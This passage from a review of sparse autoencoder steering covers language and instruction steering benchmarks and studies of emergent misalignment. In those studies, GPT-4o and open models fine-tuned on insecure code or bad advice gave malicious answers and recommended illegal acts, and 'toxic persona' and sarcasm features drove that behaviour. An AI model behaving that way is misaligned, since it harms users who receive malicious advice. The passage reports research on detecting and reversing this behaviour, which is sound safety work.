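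In the first test, the prompt asked for a translation from English without naming the target language, which had to come from steering the feature. Averaged over the three models and five languages, 93% of the steered outputs were in the right language, compared with 97% when the prompt named the language. But the average BLEU score, which measures how many sequences of words match a reference translation, was only 12 with steering, compared with 32 with prompting.

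The steered translations were mostly correct, so the low BLEU scores exaggerate the damage to translation itself. The models often kept writing after finishing the translation, adding more English sentences or strings of digits, and the test scored the first 128 tokens. If a perfect translation takes 30 tokens and 98 tokens of nonsense follow, only about 23% of the words can match, and the BLEU score falls from 100 to about 23. Failing to stop is still a side effect, though a program could partly fix it by cutting off the extra text. Stronger steering put substantially more outputs in the right language and raised BLEU slightly, even at one and a half times the original setting, so the original setting was probably not too high.

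Steering did better when the model had to read an English passage and answer an English question about it in German, Spanish or Chinese. Zwirner and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions per language:

| Method | Answers in the target language | Correct answers in that language | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 28% | 67% | 19% |
| Steering | 67% | 61% | 39% |
| Both | 92% | 65% | 60% |

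These figures are averages over the three languages. The middle column counts only answers in the target language, and its similar values suggest that steering did little damage to question answering. The prompting baseline is weak because the researchers used the base version of Llama, which is not trained to follow instructions. A chat model would probably answer in German much more often when asked. The combined result is more informative, since it shows that steering can evidently help a model follow an instruction already in its prompt.

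Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, compared language features directly with DiffMean. Their method needs text in only one language. It finds the features active in all of 100 sentences, then removes those also active in every one of 100 random-token sequences. The removed features respond to punctuation, spacing and other things found in any text. Usually fewer than five features remain.

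Wong and colleagues tested how specific these features are by removing the top two for a language from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, one layer at a time. This made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but had almost no effect on other languages. Removing the English features, however, changed little, perhaps because general concepts are entangled with English inside these models. This is better evidence of precise control than the other behavioral studies offer, but it only concerns removal. Adding a direction at high strength could still have wider effects.

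To steer the models, the researchers added each remaining feature's decoder direction in proportion to its average activation. The scores below are averages over Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The translation score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by their BLEU score. The answer score measures how many words match the reference answer.

| Method | Translation | Answers to English questions |
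|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| Prompting | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| DiffMean | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| *LangFIR* | 21.8 | 19.4 |

*LangFIR* was slightly ahead of DiffMean on average, though DiffMean did better at answering questions with Gemma 3 4B. The difference in the data they used matters more than this small lead. DiffMean had sentences with matching translations in several languages, while *LangFIR* had only sentences in the target language and worked about as well with ten of them. The method still needs labels, because someone has to know which language the sentences are in. But the result supports the idea that a dictionary can make up for scarce examples, at least for a property as common and clearly marked as language.

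### Whole instructions and removed knowledge

Steering with a language feature supplies one detail of a task already given in the prompt. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to use steering to supply the whole instruction, such as translating a sentence into French. They phrased the instruction in six ways, compared 800 inputs with and without it, and picked the features that it most often activated.

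Steering Gemma 2 2B with the single best feature never worked. Using about 15 features together worked best, and the results got worse as the number approached 30. In one comparison, 23% of outputs followed the instruction fully and 64% followed it at least loosely. A loose success could be garbled English text labelled as a French translation. He and colleagues added each feature at its average activation, so 15 features made a much larger change than one, which may partly explain why so many were needed.

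O'Brien and colleagues cite Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), who found that feature steering could also remove biology knowledge from a model. A test of removal has to show that the model's other knowledge survived, as well as that its biology score fell, because strengthening refusal in Phi-3 Mini lowered scores in every category of MMLU, including mathematics.

### Personas that nobody had listed

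In all the studies so far, researchers knew which concept they wanted before they looked for a feature. Testing the argument that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts requires a model that behaves strangely for reasons nobody knows. Emergent misalignment is one such case. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, although nothing in the training examples told it to be malicious in general.

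In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of this misalignment using an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad code and on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts. They ranked all the SAE's features by how much fine-tuning had raised their average activation.

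The researchers took the 1,000 features that had risen most, added each one to the original GPT-4o, and had another model grade the answers. They adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that most increased misalignment. They worked out what these features represented only after choosing them, by reading the texts that activated each one.

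The most effective feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play an unrestricted persona. Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Someone listing likely causes might have included malice or deception, but probably not sarcasm.

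The "toxic persona" feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it state more falsehoods, whereas a feature for satire could increase falsehoods. The researchers propose that the model learned such characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens them because they make that advice more likely. This would explain why a narrow fault spreads so widely, which a single direction for "misalignment" would not.

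The result supports the discovery argument better than any of the steering benchmarks do, but the search relied on prior knowledge of the misbehavior. The 44 prompts came from people who already knew about it, and the grader was set up to look for it. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Identifying which features mattered still required a test for the behavior, and the researchers call this a relatively straightforward case.

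Labels may have been enough for steering alone, without an SAE. Wang and colleagues describe concurrent work by Soligo and colleagues, who applied DiffMean to misaligned and aligned answers. The resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them more aligned. The SAE added an account of what the behavior consisted of, and Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods.

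The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but the misalignment score stayed at zero until the share was larger.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models. They compared models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. They then read the descriptions of the features that had risen most and chose about 30 per model. The table gives the highest rates of misaligned answers. The fine-tuned rate is from the worst of three training subjects.

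| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Best single feature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Four fifths of the features selected by description failed, but this method was much better than choosing at random. On the three smaller models, the selected features produced an average misalignment rate of 2 to 5%, while random features from the same strongly raised group produced 0.2% or less. How much a feature had risen didn't predict how well it steered. The descriptions were therefore more useful for choosing features here than in *AxBench*, although nobody could have identified the best feature from its description alone.

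Steering in the other direction could nearly restore the fine-tuned models. Weakening one feature in Gemma 2 9B brought misalignment close to 1% for all three training subjects. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed also worked. In Llama trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant reduced the misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports similar results, and also finds that many of the features that best restored a model had little ability to misalign the original model, which suggests that misalignment involves losing one character as well as gaining another.

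Fine-tuning can also reverse the damage. After Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on good health advice left 0.5% misaligned and was less effective at stopping the model from writing insecure code. This training requires good examples, but it doesn't have to be repeated for every answer, as steering does.

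The persona studies provide less evidence about the side effects of steering than about its intended effects. They limited incoherent answers to 10% when inducing misalignment, and Vetter and colleagues found that restoring a model didn't reduce its incoherence. But Phi-3 Mini could lose much of its knowledge while still writing coherent text, so a low rate of incoherence doesn't show that a model's abilities are intact. Running MMLU on the restored models would be a simple way to check their abilities.

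Vetter and colleagues also used the features to form a hypothesis they could test without steering. Among a million web documents, those that most activated the harmful features often described villains, domination or manipulation. If such text creates the harmful characters, fine-tuning on it might bring them out, but it did not do so reliably. Fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of the documents produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote using the documents as inspiration produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with only 5% incoherent. The features helped find relevant material, but its subject matter alone was not enough to cause the behavior.
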